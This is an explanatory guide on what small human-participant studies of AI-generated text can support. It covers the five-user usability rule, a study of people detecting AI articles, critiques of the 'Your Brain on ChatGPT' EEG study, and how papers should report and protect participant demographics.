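Simulation is least trustworthy for groups that are missing from the sample, which is where a team would most like to use it. If nobody over 60 took part, the team has no human judgments to correct the model's predictions of what older people like. Recruiting even five or six of them would at least reveal a gross error. Simulated participants are safer for rehearsing a study, such as finding broken links in a web form or checking that the analysis runs, because real participants will replace them before the team draws any conclusion.

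## Which claims can a few dozen people support?

A few dozen people can show that a problem exists, that some people can do a task, or that two systems differ by a large margin. They can rarely show how common the problem is, which of two similar systems is better, or how people in general would respond. Some claims in a paper can therefore be much better supported than others, even when they rest on the same participants.

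| Claim | What it takes | What 30 people can show |
|---|---|---|
| Some readers misunderstand B's summaries | One well-documented case | Enough |
| Not every daily chatbot user can spot AI text | One clear exception | Enough |
| Some people can spot AI text | One person who succeeds too often for luck | Enough |
| Readers strongly prefer B | A wide margin | Enough if the population splits about 75 to 25 or wider |
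| A third of readers misunderstand B's summaries | A large random sample | If 10 of 30 do, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 51% |
| Readers slightly prefer B (55 to 45) | More than 1,000 votes | Almost nothing |
| Readers like A and B equally | Over 200 votes to rule out a split wider than 60 to 40 | Too little |
| B harms fewer than one reader in 1,000 | About 3,000 people and no harm | If none of the 30 is harmed, that the rate is probably below 10% |
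| People prefer B | Varied people, texts and settings | Only what similar people would prefer on similar texts |

A claim that something exists depends more on the quality of one observation than on the number of participants. Suppose a participant reads a summary and concludes that a minister has resigned, when the article says only that she might. If the team confirms that the participant read the summary properly and that its wording explains the mistake, this one case shows that the summary can mislead a reader, whatever the other participants thought.

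A convenience sample is good enough for finding problems, because a student's misreading of a sentence is as real as anyone else's. Skewed recruitment mainly affects which problems turn up. For example, a study of students is unlikely to reveal that a chatbot's explanations confuse people who have never used one.

### How many problems five people find

If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that none of n randomly chosen users runs into it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore

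1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A team that tests five people has an 84% chance of seeing a problem that affects 31% of users, but only a 23% chance of seeing one that affects 5%. To have an 85% chance of seeing the rarer problem, the team needs to test 37 people.

The 31% figure comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted the formula to data from 11 evaluations of software, such as word processors and telephone banking. Users tried the software in five of these evaluations, and evaluators inspected it in the other six. The chance that one person would find an average problem averaged 31% across the evaluations but ranged from 12% to 58%. Five people would find 47% of the problems at the lowest rate and 99% at the highest.

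Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, turned the average into a famous rule: test no more than five people at a time, and run as many small tests as the budget allows. The rule makes most sense for a team that fixes what it finds and then tests again, and it was never a general standard for sample size. Even in the 1993 paper's examples, the most profitable number of test users was 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one.

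Critics object that the rule relies on an average. Suppose half of a system's problems each affect 57% of users and the other half each affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five people would find only 61% of the problems, because they would catch nearly all the common ones and miss most of the rare ones. Putting the average into the formula overstates how many problems a test will find whenever some problems affect more users than others.

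One of Nielsen and Landauer's own datasets shows signs of this. Fifteen people tested a set of office programs and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. Dividing those 76 problems by the 15 people gives a standard estimate of how many new problems the next person would find, about 5. The fitted formula predicts about 3.

Results also vary from one group of five to the next. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

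The rule can fail badly on complex websites. Human Factors International describes a 2001 study by Spool and Schroeder in which the first five users found only 35% of the problems that the whole test identified. By the formula, each person had only about an 8% chance of finding an average problem. Even when a test finds many problems, it can miss the important ones. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* found that the formula worked for simple counts in its data, but that the results could be highly misleading once the researchers considered how frequent and severe the problems were.

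MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* defends a narrower version of the rule. Five users find about 85% of the obvious problems (those that affect more than a third of users) if everyone does realistic tasks with clear goals. A team that changes the tasks or the type of user has to start again.

Studies of AI text often don't meet these conditions. People ask a chatbot different things, and it may answer the same question differently each time, so each participant sees only a small part of what the system can do. This makes some failures much harder to find than a badly placed button. Showing everyone the same saved answers makes problems in those answers easier to find, but doesn't reveal problems in the system's other answers.

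A team can estimate how many problems remain by checking how much its participants' findings overlap. Nielsen and Landauer give a simple version for two people:

p = 2 − (problems a pair finds / problems one person finds)

total problems = problems one person finds / p

If one person finds 8 problems on average and a pair finds 14, p (the chance that one person finds a given problem) is 0.25 and the estimated total is 32. Five people would then find about 24. In the 1993 data, estimates of the total from three people typically varied by 34%, and those from ten people by 5%. The estimate still tends to be too low if many problems are rare. It is mainly useful for showing when a list is far from complete and the team clearly needs more participants, as when each new person finds mostly new problems.

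### One person as a complete experiment

Researchers can also learn a lot from one participant who repeats a task many times. If someone correctly labels 58 of 60 articles as human-written or AI-written, that is enough to show that at least one person can tell them apart, because guessing would produce a score that high about once in 600 trillion attempts.

Psychologists who study vision and hearing have long collected hundreds or thousands of responses from a handful of people. Philip Smith and Daniel Little defended this approach in *Small Is Beautiful* (2018). The researcher analyses each person's data as a separate experiment and treats every further participant as a replication. The statistical power to detect an effect within one person comes from the number of trials that person completes.

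Analyzing each person's results separately can reveal patterns that an average hides. Suppose six people each check 200 statements with an AI assistant and 200 without. If three are 20 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and three are 20 points less accurate, the average change is zero. A standard analysis might find no effect, while six separate analyses would each find a large one.

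The approach works best when people can repeat a task without getting tired or learning the answers, and when the underlying process is similar in everyone. Basic vision varies less from person to person than taste in prose does.

The number of people determines how far a result of this kind applies to a population. If five randomly drawn people all succeed, the lowest plausible share of the population that can succeed is the value of p for which

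p⁵ = 0.05

This gives p = 0.55. If fewer than 55% of the population could do the task, five successes out of five would happen less than 5% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at least about 55% can. Ten successes out of ten would raise the lower limit to 74%, and 20 out of 20 would raise it to 86%. One failure among the five would reduce the limit from 55% to 34%.

### Five people who could spot AI text

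In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people judge whether each of 300 English nonfiction articles was written by a human or an AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. Language models wrote the other half; they were given the titles and subtitles of the human articles and told to write articles of similar length. The annotators judged 60 articles in each of five rounds and explained every decision in a paragraph.

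Russell and colleagues first tested five freelancers with different backgrounds. Four rarely or never used language models for writing and performed close to chance. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. They then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth freelancer's, and all four did well on the same articles. These four and the fifth freelancer became the expert panel.

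The table shows the panel's results. OpenAI's o1-Pro generated the AI articles in the last two rounds, and in the final round the researchers instructed it to make its writing seem more human.

| | AI articles caught, all rounds | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, made more human | Human articles wrongly called AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| Annotator 2 | 88% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
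| Annotator 3 | 59% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Annotator 4 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Annotator 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 99% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

These results show that some people could recognise AI articles from 2024 without special training. They also show that frequent use of language models does not guarantee this ability. Annotator 3 used them often and did well in the first three rounds, but missed all 30 AI articles in the last one.

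The difference between the groups is large enough to detect with very few people. If experience made no difference, the chance that all four experienced newcomers would do better than all four inexperienced annotators would be 1 in 70. But the study doesn't show that using language models caused the difference, because people who edit text for a living may notice more in any text.

The results can't show what share of frequent users have this ability. The "at least 55%" calculation doesn't apply, because the first expert joined the panel after an outstanding score. Only the other four were a new test of the idea, and four successes out of four would support a lower limit of 47%. Even that limit would hold only if the four had been drawn at random from all frequent users, but they were freelancers the researchers chose for their similar backgrounds.

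The majority vote got 299 of the 300 articles right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 98.1% to 99.9%. This interval describes how well the same five people would do on similar articles, and another panel could do much worse. A correct verdict needs three correct answers out of five, so the other annotators were able to outvote Annotator 3, but three people like Annotator 3 would have outvoted the other two.

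Russell and colleagues acknowledge that more participants would have strengthened claims about the population, and explain that each annotator cost $865. They say the panel shows the "human upper bound" on detection without training. It shows a lower bound, since the best human detectors are at least as good as the best of these five. Their title makes the much broader claim that people who often write with ChatGPT "are accurate and robust detectors".

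### How often conclusions outgrow the sample

Broad conclusions like this are common. Peters and Carman examined 220 papers, published between 2012 and mid-2022, that used human participants to test explanations of AI decisions. Of these papers, 88% gave no reason for their sample size. None of the 27 purely qualitative papers gave one, although they could have appealed to saturation.

Peters and Carman also classified how widely each paper generalised. They called a conclusion "restricted" if it referred to the participants, a specific population such as American users, or what happened in the study. They called it "unrestricted" if it referred to users or people in general, or implied that the result held in any setting. 68% of the papers contained an unrestricted conclusion, and 85% of those papers gave no reason for their sample size.

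The 68% may overstate the problem somewhat, because one broad sentence was enough for a paper to count as unrestricted, even if the rest was carefully worded. The coding was reasonably consistent, though. Two people not involved in the research classified a quarter of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement with the original coding was 0.66 and 0.74.

Among the 126 quantitative papers, those with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples (correlation 0.17, confidence interval −0.01 to 0.34, p = 0.061). Larger samples might have justified the broad conclusions, so Peters and Carman take this result as a sign that many of them lacked support. However, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that no relationship exists. When Peters and Carman excluded papers without peer review, the correlation rose to 0.21 and became significant (p = 0.027). Broad claims may therefore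 go with slightly larger samples, though the relationship is too weak to suggest that researchers choose their wording according to sample size.

Even a large sample can't justify a claim about everyone if it comes from a narrow group. The stronger evidence of overgeneralisation is that researchers often hadn't checked who their participants were. In 107 of 152 papers that reported testing ordinary users, there was no sign that the researchers had asked about experience with AI or computing, which can change how people respond to explanations. Researchers still drew unrestricted conclusions in 84 of those 107.

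Peters and Carman suggest fixing such sentences with qualifiers and the past tense. They would change "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations" to a statement about what participants preferred. This is an improvement, but readers still can't tell which other people the result might apply to. Another of their corrections changes a claim about human understanding to one about "many people's" understanding, but a small study may not support a claim about many people either.

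### What happened to a study of 54 essay writers

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people had 20 minutes to write an essay in each of three sessions, on topics from the SAT, a US university admissions test. One group of 18 could use only ChatGPT, another group could search the web without AI answers, and the rest had no tools. An electroencephalography (EEG) cap with 32 electrodes recorded electrical activity from each person's scalp. Afterwards, an interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from their essay, among other questions.

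The table shows how many people in each group quoted a sentence correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

In the first session, the gap between the ChatGPT group and the group without tools was 89 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61 to 97. Thirty-six people are easily enough to establish a difference this large. By the third session, the gap was 22 points, with an interval from −5 to 47, so chance could explain it. Kosmyna and colleagues had expected a change because participants now knew that the question was coming. In the second session, 14 people quoted correctly after writing with ChatGPT, so using it doesn't prevent people from remembering their essays.

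The EEG results are harder to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues estimated how strongly activity at each electrode influenced activity at the others, and reported that this connectivity was strongest without tools and weakest with ChatGPT. According to the 2025 Scientific American article *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean someone is more engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed.

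The most worrying claim relies on the fewest people, the 18 participants who returned for an optional fourth session and wrote again on one of their earlier topics. Nine switched from using ChatGPT to writing without tools, and the other nine did the reverse. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than the group without tools had reached in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a lasting harm from relying on a tool for thinking. But according to the paper's summary table, the former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than that group had in its first session. They were writing without tools for the first time in the study, so less practice could also explain the weaker connectivity.

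Seven of the nine people in one group couldn't quote anything from their fourth essay, compared with one in the other group. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few people (p of about 0.015). But the paper is inconsistent about which group the seven were in. In the results section, they are in the "LLM‑assisted group", which seems to mean people who were now using ChatGPT. In the discussion, they are people who had just stopped using it. If the results section is right, this repeats the finding from the first session. Only the discussion's version would suggest an effect that lasts after people stop using ChatGPT.

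#### From the paper to the headlines

The warning of "a likely decrease in learning skills" in the full paper's abstract goes well beyond these results. The study tested memory for a sentence, not how well people learned to write or reason. According to the abstract, the ChatGPT group also did worse than the group without tools at all levels, including scoring, although the paper's summary mentions high scores for essays by former ChatGPT users in the last session.

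The project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is more cautious. It calls the study preliminary and refers to a need to "explore further any potential changes in learning skills" rather than a likely decrease. It also notes that the participants came from a few universities close to each other, that ChatGPT was the only language model used, and that the results may not apply to other tasks.

Time magazine told readers that the sample was relatively small and that the paper had not been peer reviewed, but it also said that language models could harm learning, "especially for younger users". The participants were aged 18 to 39, with an average age of 23, and the study didn't compare age groups. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, the coverage soon turned into headlines that ChatGPT was making people dumber.

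Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "terrifying findings". The request had limited effect. In September 2026, the headline of Betts (2026), *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study*, still called the results "horrifying". In December, the French headline of Coirault (2026), *Cette étude du MIT est accablante*, called the study damning and said that ChatGPT was making us stupid.

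Researchers have misdescribed the study too. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) calls it a "large-scale EEG study". *Prober.ai* (2026) says the effect persisted when participants were told to treat ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", but the original study's description of its groups includes no such condition. By contrast, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives both sample sizes, 54 overall and 18 in the last session.

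#### Critics and defenders

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed critique in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They praise the dataset but argue that the study had too few people for the number of comparisons it made. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants for 95% power to detect a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% power, the same calculation gives about 100 participants, and with the study's 54 the power is roughly 50%. The study was therefore too small to detect medium-sized effects reliably, but this doesn't undermine the first quoting result, which was much larger.

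The criticism of the EEG analysis is more serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes. Without a correction, that many tests would produce about 50 false positives even if the tools made no difference. They say they corrected for multiple comparisons where these were involved, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell exactly how. Stanković and colleagues also point out that Kosmyna's team counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer such connections doesn't prove that a group had weaker brain activity overall. In the beta frequency band, the same method suggests more engagement with ChatGPT than without tools.

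Stanković and colleagues also found that the web search group doesn't fit the idea of cognitive debt, because its members relied on an outside tool yet could quote from their first essay about as well as people without one. They list several reporting errors in the paper. For example, it concludes that people without tools were more satisfied with their essays, but in the first session 15 of the 18 were satisfied, compared with 17 in the ChatGPT group and all 18 in the search group. The reported ages are also inconsistent. If anyone in the sample was 39, the standard deviation must be above 2 years, but the paper gives 1.69.

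Other critics focus on the interpretation. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical. In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, the neuroscientist Adam Green said that the small last session added uncertainty and that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic might use different mental resources from writing about a new one.

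Green also gave the best argument for taking the study seriously, which is that its results fit creativity researchers' existing worry that people who rely on AI for ideas may get less practice at having their own. Kosmyna and Hauptmann defend releasing the paper before peer review by arguing that people are adopting language models very quickly and early feedback would help. These are reasons to run a larger study, but they don't strengthen the evidence from the last session.

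### Constraints on generality

In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement. In it, the researchers specify which people, materials and procedures they expect their result to apply to, and why. Peters and Carman recommend the same practice for research on AI explanations.

Researchers can make a conclusion testable by saying which people it should apply to. If they say that a result should hold for other university students but may not hold for professional writers, someone else can check that prediction. The usual caveat, "Our sample was small and may not be representative," applies to almost any study and gives readers nothing to test. A conclusion can also be too narrow. If researchers limit it to the 54 people they tested, no later study can prove it wrong, and nobody else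 can use it.

The reasons a paper gives for each limitation matter more than the length of the discussion. A paper doesn't need to mention participants' eye colour, which is unlikely to affect whether they remember an essay. Whether they expect a memory test does matter, because the results changed once participants knew about it.

The claim that ChatGPT use leads to "a likely decrease in learning skills" could then become:

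In the first session, none of the 18 participants who wrote with ChatGPT could correctly quote a sentence from their essay, compared with 16 of the 18 who wrote without tools. Once participants expected the question, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The study did not measure learning.

A statement of constraints on generality could follow it:

The first-session result should apply to other university students who write a short essay under time pressure, can copy text from a chatbot, and do not expect to be asked about it. It may not apply to people who write about subjects they care about, who have more reason to remember the text, or to people who use a chatbot only to correct their grammar, who produce more of the text themselves. The study included no schoolchildren and nobody over 39, so it provides no evidence about either group. The fourth-session results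 come from two groups of nine volunteers. They need to be replicated with new topics and with a comparison group that keeps using the same tool.

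## What should a report say about its participants?

A report should give enough detail for readers to compare the participants with the people the conclusion is about. For example, readers can't easily judge a claim that a result should hold for other university students if the paper doesn't mention that every participant studied computer science. For most small studies, the necessary details fit into a paragraph and a small table, but the most widely used standards in AI text research omit some of them.

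### What existing standards cover

The most detailed standard for evaluations of AI text is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form with questions about a study's texts, participants and procedures. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the current version. Authors who submit papers to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) must complete a separate checklist on responsible research from ACL Rolling Review, the association's reviewing system.

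Other standards come from neighbouring fields. The American Psychological Association (APA) has general reporting standards, the SAGER guidelines cover sex and gender, and TRIPOD-LLM covers medical studies of language models. In 2025, AI researchers published a checklist for human baselines, which are human scores used for comparison with a model's scores.

| Standard | What authors report about participants | Is it compulsory? |
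|---|---|---|
| Belz and Thomson's datasheet | Number, expertise, type of payment, recruitment, training, links to the researchers, other known traits | No, though some organisers request it |
| ACL Rolling Review's checklist | Recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review, basic demographics and geography | Authors must answer, but may answer "No" with a reason |
| APA standards | Eligibility, demographics, traits relevant to the topic, dates, payment, planned and actual sample size, losses at each stage | Depends on the journal |
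| SAGER guidelines | How the study took sex and gender into account, reasons for excluding either sex, results by sex or gender where appropriate | Depends on the journal |
| Human-baseline checklist | Population of interest, sampling, eligibility, sample size | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Number of annotators, their background and their agreement | Depends on the journal |

The ACL checklist includes five questions about human participants, but none is about how many there were. An author could truthfully answer "Yes" to all five without reporting the sample size.

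The datasheet has a field for the number of participants, but authors should count only people whose judgments contribute to the results. It also has questions about quality checks and exclusion rules, but no field for the number of people excluded. Age, gender, education and location share one text box for "other characteristics", where authors should give numbers for each subgroup.

The datasheet's questions on statistical power are easy to misread because they are in the part about the sample of texts, not the part about participants. A team with 1,000 texts and three participants could therefore report high power, although the study would provide little evidence about readers in general. Under the instructions, every evaluation should include a power analysis, but authors who didn't do one can enter "N/A".

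### A minimum account

The APA standards come closest to what a small study of AI text needs, although their demographic items are general. Combining the standards gives a short list:

- the target population, and how and where the team recruited
- the dates of the study
- the pay and the length of a session
- any training, and any connection between participants and researchers
- the numbers of people invited, excluded and analysed, with reasons for exclusions
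- counts by age, gender, education, language, country, relevant expertise and use of AI
- the wording of these questions and the number of people who didn't answer
- the same counts for each condition, if different people judged different systems

A report should give the dates of the study because people's experience with AI changes quickly, as it did among the PRISM participants within two years. It should also say how many people were invited, which helps readers judge how selective the sample is. If 24 out of 30 people accept, they probably resemble the group the team approached, but if 24 out of 3,000 accept, they may be unusually keen on AI.

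*Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024) reports pay and exclusions well. The researchers recruited 201 people through an economics laboratory in Strasbourg, removed two who dropped out, and paid the rest €15 each. The average session lasted 27 minutes, so readers can work out that the pay was about €33 an hour.

The study also shows why it is useful to report demographics for each condition. Its three groups judged different kinds of work, and the table lists their "mean gender" as 0.66, 0.67 and 0.83, a difference that a combined average would have hidden. Readers can't interpret these averages without knowing which gender the researchers coded as 1, so plain counts would be clearer.

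Counts are also better than percentages in a small sample. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (2024) gives both for its 50 raters, and it lists groups of seven and eight people as 15% each, when they are 14% and 16%. The error is harmless, but readers can detect it only because the paper includes the counts.

### The account written out for 24 people

Suppose the team with 24 participants uses a between-subjects design. Its account could read:

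The study is about adults in the UK who read news in English at least once a week. From 2 to 13 March 2026, the researchers emailed 150 people on a university's mailing list for staff and students, and offered £12 for a 45-minute online session. Thirty-one people replied, but three did not read news every week. The software randomly assigned the other 28 to system A or system B, 14 to each. One person in A's group and two in B's left early. The researchers excluded another person in A's group for failing both attention checks, under a rule they had set beforehand. The remaining 24 all lived in the UK. None had worked as a journalist or editor, and the researchers knew none of them. Twelve described themselves as women and ten as men, while two gave another answer or none. Participants practised on two summaries before they began. The budget determined the sample size, which gives 80% power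 to detect a difference of about 1.4 points on the five-point scale.

| | Rated A | Rated B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Aged 35 or over | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| University degree | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| No degree | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Education not answered | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First language English | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Another first language | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Uses a chatbot at least weekly | 4 | 9 | 13 |
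| Uses one less often or never | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Readers can now see that the sample is much younger than the target population, that everyone came from one university, and that B's group included more than twice as many regular chatbot users as A's. If such users rated every summary half a point lower than other people did, this imbalance alone would put A's average about 0.2 points above B's (5/12 × 0.5).

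Random assignment would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. The standard error already allows for chance imbalances, so the gap doesn't invalidate the study. But a reader who knows about it can ask whether the result changes when the analysis adjusts for chatbot use.

An appendix should give the exact questions participants were asked about their background, because a word like "country" can refer to nationality, residence or upbringing. *Reading between the Lines* (2025), a study of communication gaps between cultures, asked people where they had spent most of their time before turning 18. This suits a study of cultural knowledge better than asking about nationality, since people can be nationals of a country they didn't grow up in. Asking "In the past month, how often did you use a chatbot?" gets a clearer answer about AI use than "Are you familiar with AI?"

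A report should count missing answers as a separate category. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) lists 12 students, 15 non-students and three people with missing data, so students make up 40% of all participants but 44% of those whose status is known. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) had 23 participants and several optional questions, and it gives the number of people who answered each one.

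Teams often put background questions at the end so that they don't influence the judgments. But people who leave early never reach them, so the team can't tell whether a particular group was more likely to drop out. Asking about the one or two most important traits at the beginning avoids this.

### Is a sample of 115 people "balanced"?

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* describes its participants better than most papers do. They rated short stories by people and by AI without knowing which were which. The researchers concluded that the ratings reflect "a highly balanced mix of expert and general-user perspectives", but the counts only partly support this.

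| Trait | Participants |
|---|---|
| Gender | 68 men, 47 women |
| Age | 31 aged 18–24, 24 aged 25–34, 7 aged 35–44, 53 aged 45 or over |
| Education | 73 with a university degree, 40 without, 2 other |
| Native language | 105 Italian, 8 English, 2 other |
| Use of language models | 25 never, 8 out of curiosity, 36 occasionally, 26 often, 20 almost daily or more |

Experience with AI is well spread, with 33 people who had little or none, 36 occasional users and 46 frequent ones. But using a chatbot often doesn't make someone an expert, especially on fiction. The researchers write that they recruited domain experts, including professors, but the table doesn't show how many. Only three participants had a PhD, so there were probably few professors.

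The gender split of 59% to 41% is not a major concern, because a random sample from an evenly split population would be at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The age distribution is more unusual, with almost half the participants under 35, almost half 45 or over, and only 6% in between. The oldest age category has no upper limit, so readers can't tell whether the 53 people in it were mostly around 50 or mostly around 75.

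The most serious question is which language participants read the stories in. The human stories came from an English-language Reddit forum, and the study offered every story in both English and Italian. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, while each AI model translated its own. Since 91% of participants were native Italian speakers, many of them probably read the Italian versions, in which an AI had chosen the wording of the human stories.

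Translation could affect the main comparison. Participants rated the AI stories higher for authenticity, which the study defined as a genuine and personal voice (3.50 against 3.27). A translation that weakened each writer's voice could produce this difference, but readers might also have found the AI stories more personal. The table gives participants' native languages, but not how many of the 441 evaluations were of Italian texts. The researchers recorded the language of every evaluation and made their data public, so anyone could compare the ratings by language.

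A table of participants also doesn't show how much each group contributed to the results. People could rate as many stories as they liked. If the frequent AI users rated more stories than others, the ratings would be less balanced than the sample. A second column with the number of evaluations from each group would show each group's share.

A sample is balanced only relative to some population. These participants might be a reasonable start for studying Italian readers, although the share with degrees is far higher than among Italian adults. The study had eight native English speakers, so it provides very little evidence about how such readers would judge the original stories. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* has the same problem on a smaller scale. It describes its evaluation as balanced because the raters had diverse backgrounds, but 34 of the 50 were men and all had studied science,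 technology, engineering, mathematics or business-related subjects.

### Asking about gender

The creativity study's table lists only men and women, so readers can't tell whether the form offered only those two options or included others that nobody chose. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* avoids this ambiguity by reporting that no one chose its third category, "diverse".

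Researchers can ask a simple question, "How do you describe your gender?", with the options "woman", "man", "non-binary", "another description" (with a text box) and "prefer not to say". They shouldn't guess gender from names or voices. In its checklist, ACL Rolling Review prefers self-reported traits, and authors who infer them should explain how. Sex is a separate question, and most studies of AI text have no reason to include it.

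Offering more gender options helps little if researchers then discard the answers. Hagen, Miratrix and Gajos (2025), in *Toward Accounting for the Effects of Gender Socialization in Quantitative Research*, searched three 2024 human-computer interaction conferences for quantitative papers about gender. They found five, all of which treated gender as binary. Two had collected data from non-binary participants but excluded them from the analysis, one because of a gender imbalance and the other because there were very few such participants. Five papers are too few to estimate how common this is, but one might expect the most care in papers specifically about gender.

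Non-binary participants should stay in the rest of a study even when there are too few of them to estimate a separate result. If one of 24 participants is non-binary and the question is whether readers prefer system A or B, that person's preference counts as much as anyone else's. The team can include all 24 in the main result and leave that person out only of any comparison between men and women. The paper should give the number of people in each analysis.

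Hagen and colleagues also question how much a gender category explains. They repeated three tests of mental abilities on which men and women had previously differed, and added seven questions about attitudes to traditional masculine norms. The studies had about 248,000 participants in the largest and 7,700 in each of the other two. In two of the three, the answers to the added questions accounted statistically for more than half of the gender difference. A difference between men and women in one country may therefore be absent where people grow up with other expectations.

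Small studies can't copy this method, because estimating seven additional effects from 24 people would mostly add noise. The questions also worked differently for non-binary participants, so Hagen and colleagues don't present them as a finished replacement for gender categories. A small study should report gender to describe its sample and be cautious about using it to explain the results.

### When a small table identifies someone

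Detailed reporting can identify participants. *MindTailor* (2026) had five psychology experts evaluate emotional support written by AI. The paper describes them as four women and one man, all Korean, in their mid-20s to early 30s, and recruited through professional networks. Someone who knows those networks might be able to name the man. This would matter little if the paper gave only averages, but publishing each evaluator's scores would reveal his opinions.

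The risk of identifying a participant depends on how many people could fit the description. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had 61 annotators, including one each from Romania, Zimbabwe, Korea, Kenya and Nigeria. One Kenyan is much easier to identify in a single laboratory than in a worldwide online panel.

Readers can also combine two harmless tables to learn more about a participant than either table shows alone. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) broke down its 30 evaluators by language and age in one table and by language and gender in another. Several cells contain one person. Everyone in one language group had the same gender, so readers can tell both the age band and the gender of anyone in that group who is alone in an age band. The researchers had contacted about half of the evaluators directly, which makes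 it more likely that colleagues would recognize them.

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) had 26 volunteers evaluate replies to hate speech. It reports that one was non-binary and how many belonged to each group the hate speech targeted. Membership of these groups is relevant to the task, but it is also sensitive, so researchers should be especially careful not to link it to age, occupation or individual answers.

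The invented study above gives gender only for the whole sample and combines "another answer" with "no answer". If it had instead listed six women and five men in each group of 12, readers could subtract to find that each group had one person in neither category, even if the table left that row out. Hiding a small cell therefore works only if readers can't calculate it from the remaining numbers. However, the combined category also prevents readers from knowing whether the study included any non-binary people.

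A public data file needs more protection than a table. Five traits with two values each make 32 combinations. If all were equally common, about 12 of 24 participants would have a combination nobody else in the study shared. An acquaintance who knew one of these people's traits could find that person's ratings in a file with one row per participant. The team can publish the ratings with only the most relevant trait attached, or give other researchers the full file under an agreement.

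### Do checklists change what papers report?

The best evidence on checklists comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 1,603 papers from major language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2025, a period that includes years before and after the ACL checklist appeared in 2022. A language model extracted details of 2,667 annotation tasks, which the researchers treated separately because one paper may contain several. For each task, they calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported.

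Reporting improved over the period. Papers often described recruitment, expertise and the amount of annotation, but they also often left out training, language ability, pay and demographics, especially when people were evaluating a model's output.

Something other than the checklist may have caused the improvement. The first datasheet appeared in 2021, and researchers had been criticising poor reporting for years. Kunilovskaya and colleagues excluded LREC, a conference on language resources, because its reporting culture differs, so they had no comparison with conferences outside the ACL system. Equal improvement at similar conferences without a checklist would suggest that the checklist had little effect.

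The extraction was also imperfect. On a test set of 41 papers, the model's agreement with the final human answers was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Two people working separately reached 0.59. The model was about as consistent as a person, but neither was consistent enough for small changes in the percentages to be meaningful.

The checklist hasn't solved the problem. One of its questions is whether authors reported the full instructions given to participants, but only around half of the papers that Mei and colleagues analysed included guidelines for the evaluation task or justified the choice of qualities to rate. They point out that authors complete checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely verify the answers. ACL Rolling Review may reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to answer, but it accepts a justified "No". This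 is reasonable because some information is unavailable, though it also lets authors complete the checklist without reporting everything it covers.

ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025. This may help, because readers can now compare the checklist answers with the paper and notice any mismatch.

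#### Two completed datasheets

A completed form can still mislead readers. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students judged whether simplified insurance texts kept their legal meaning. The study's datasheet reports a statistical power of 0.33. This figure describes a comparison between two automatic scoring methods on the sample of texts, but a reader might take it as the power of the five-person panel.

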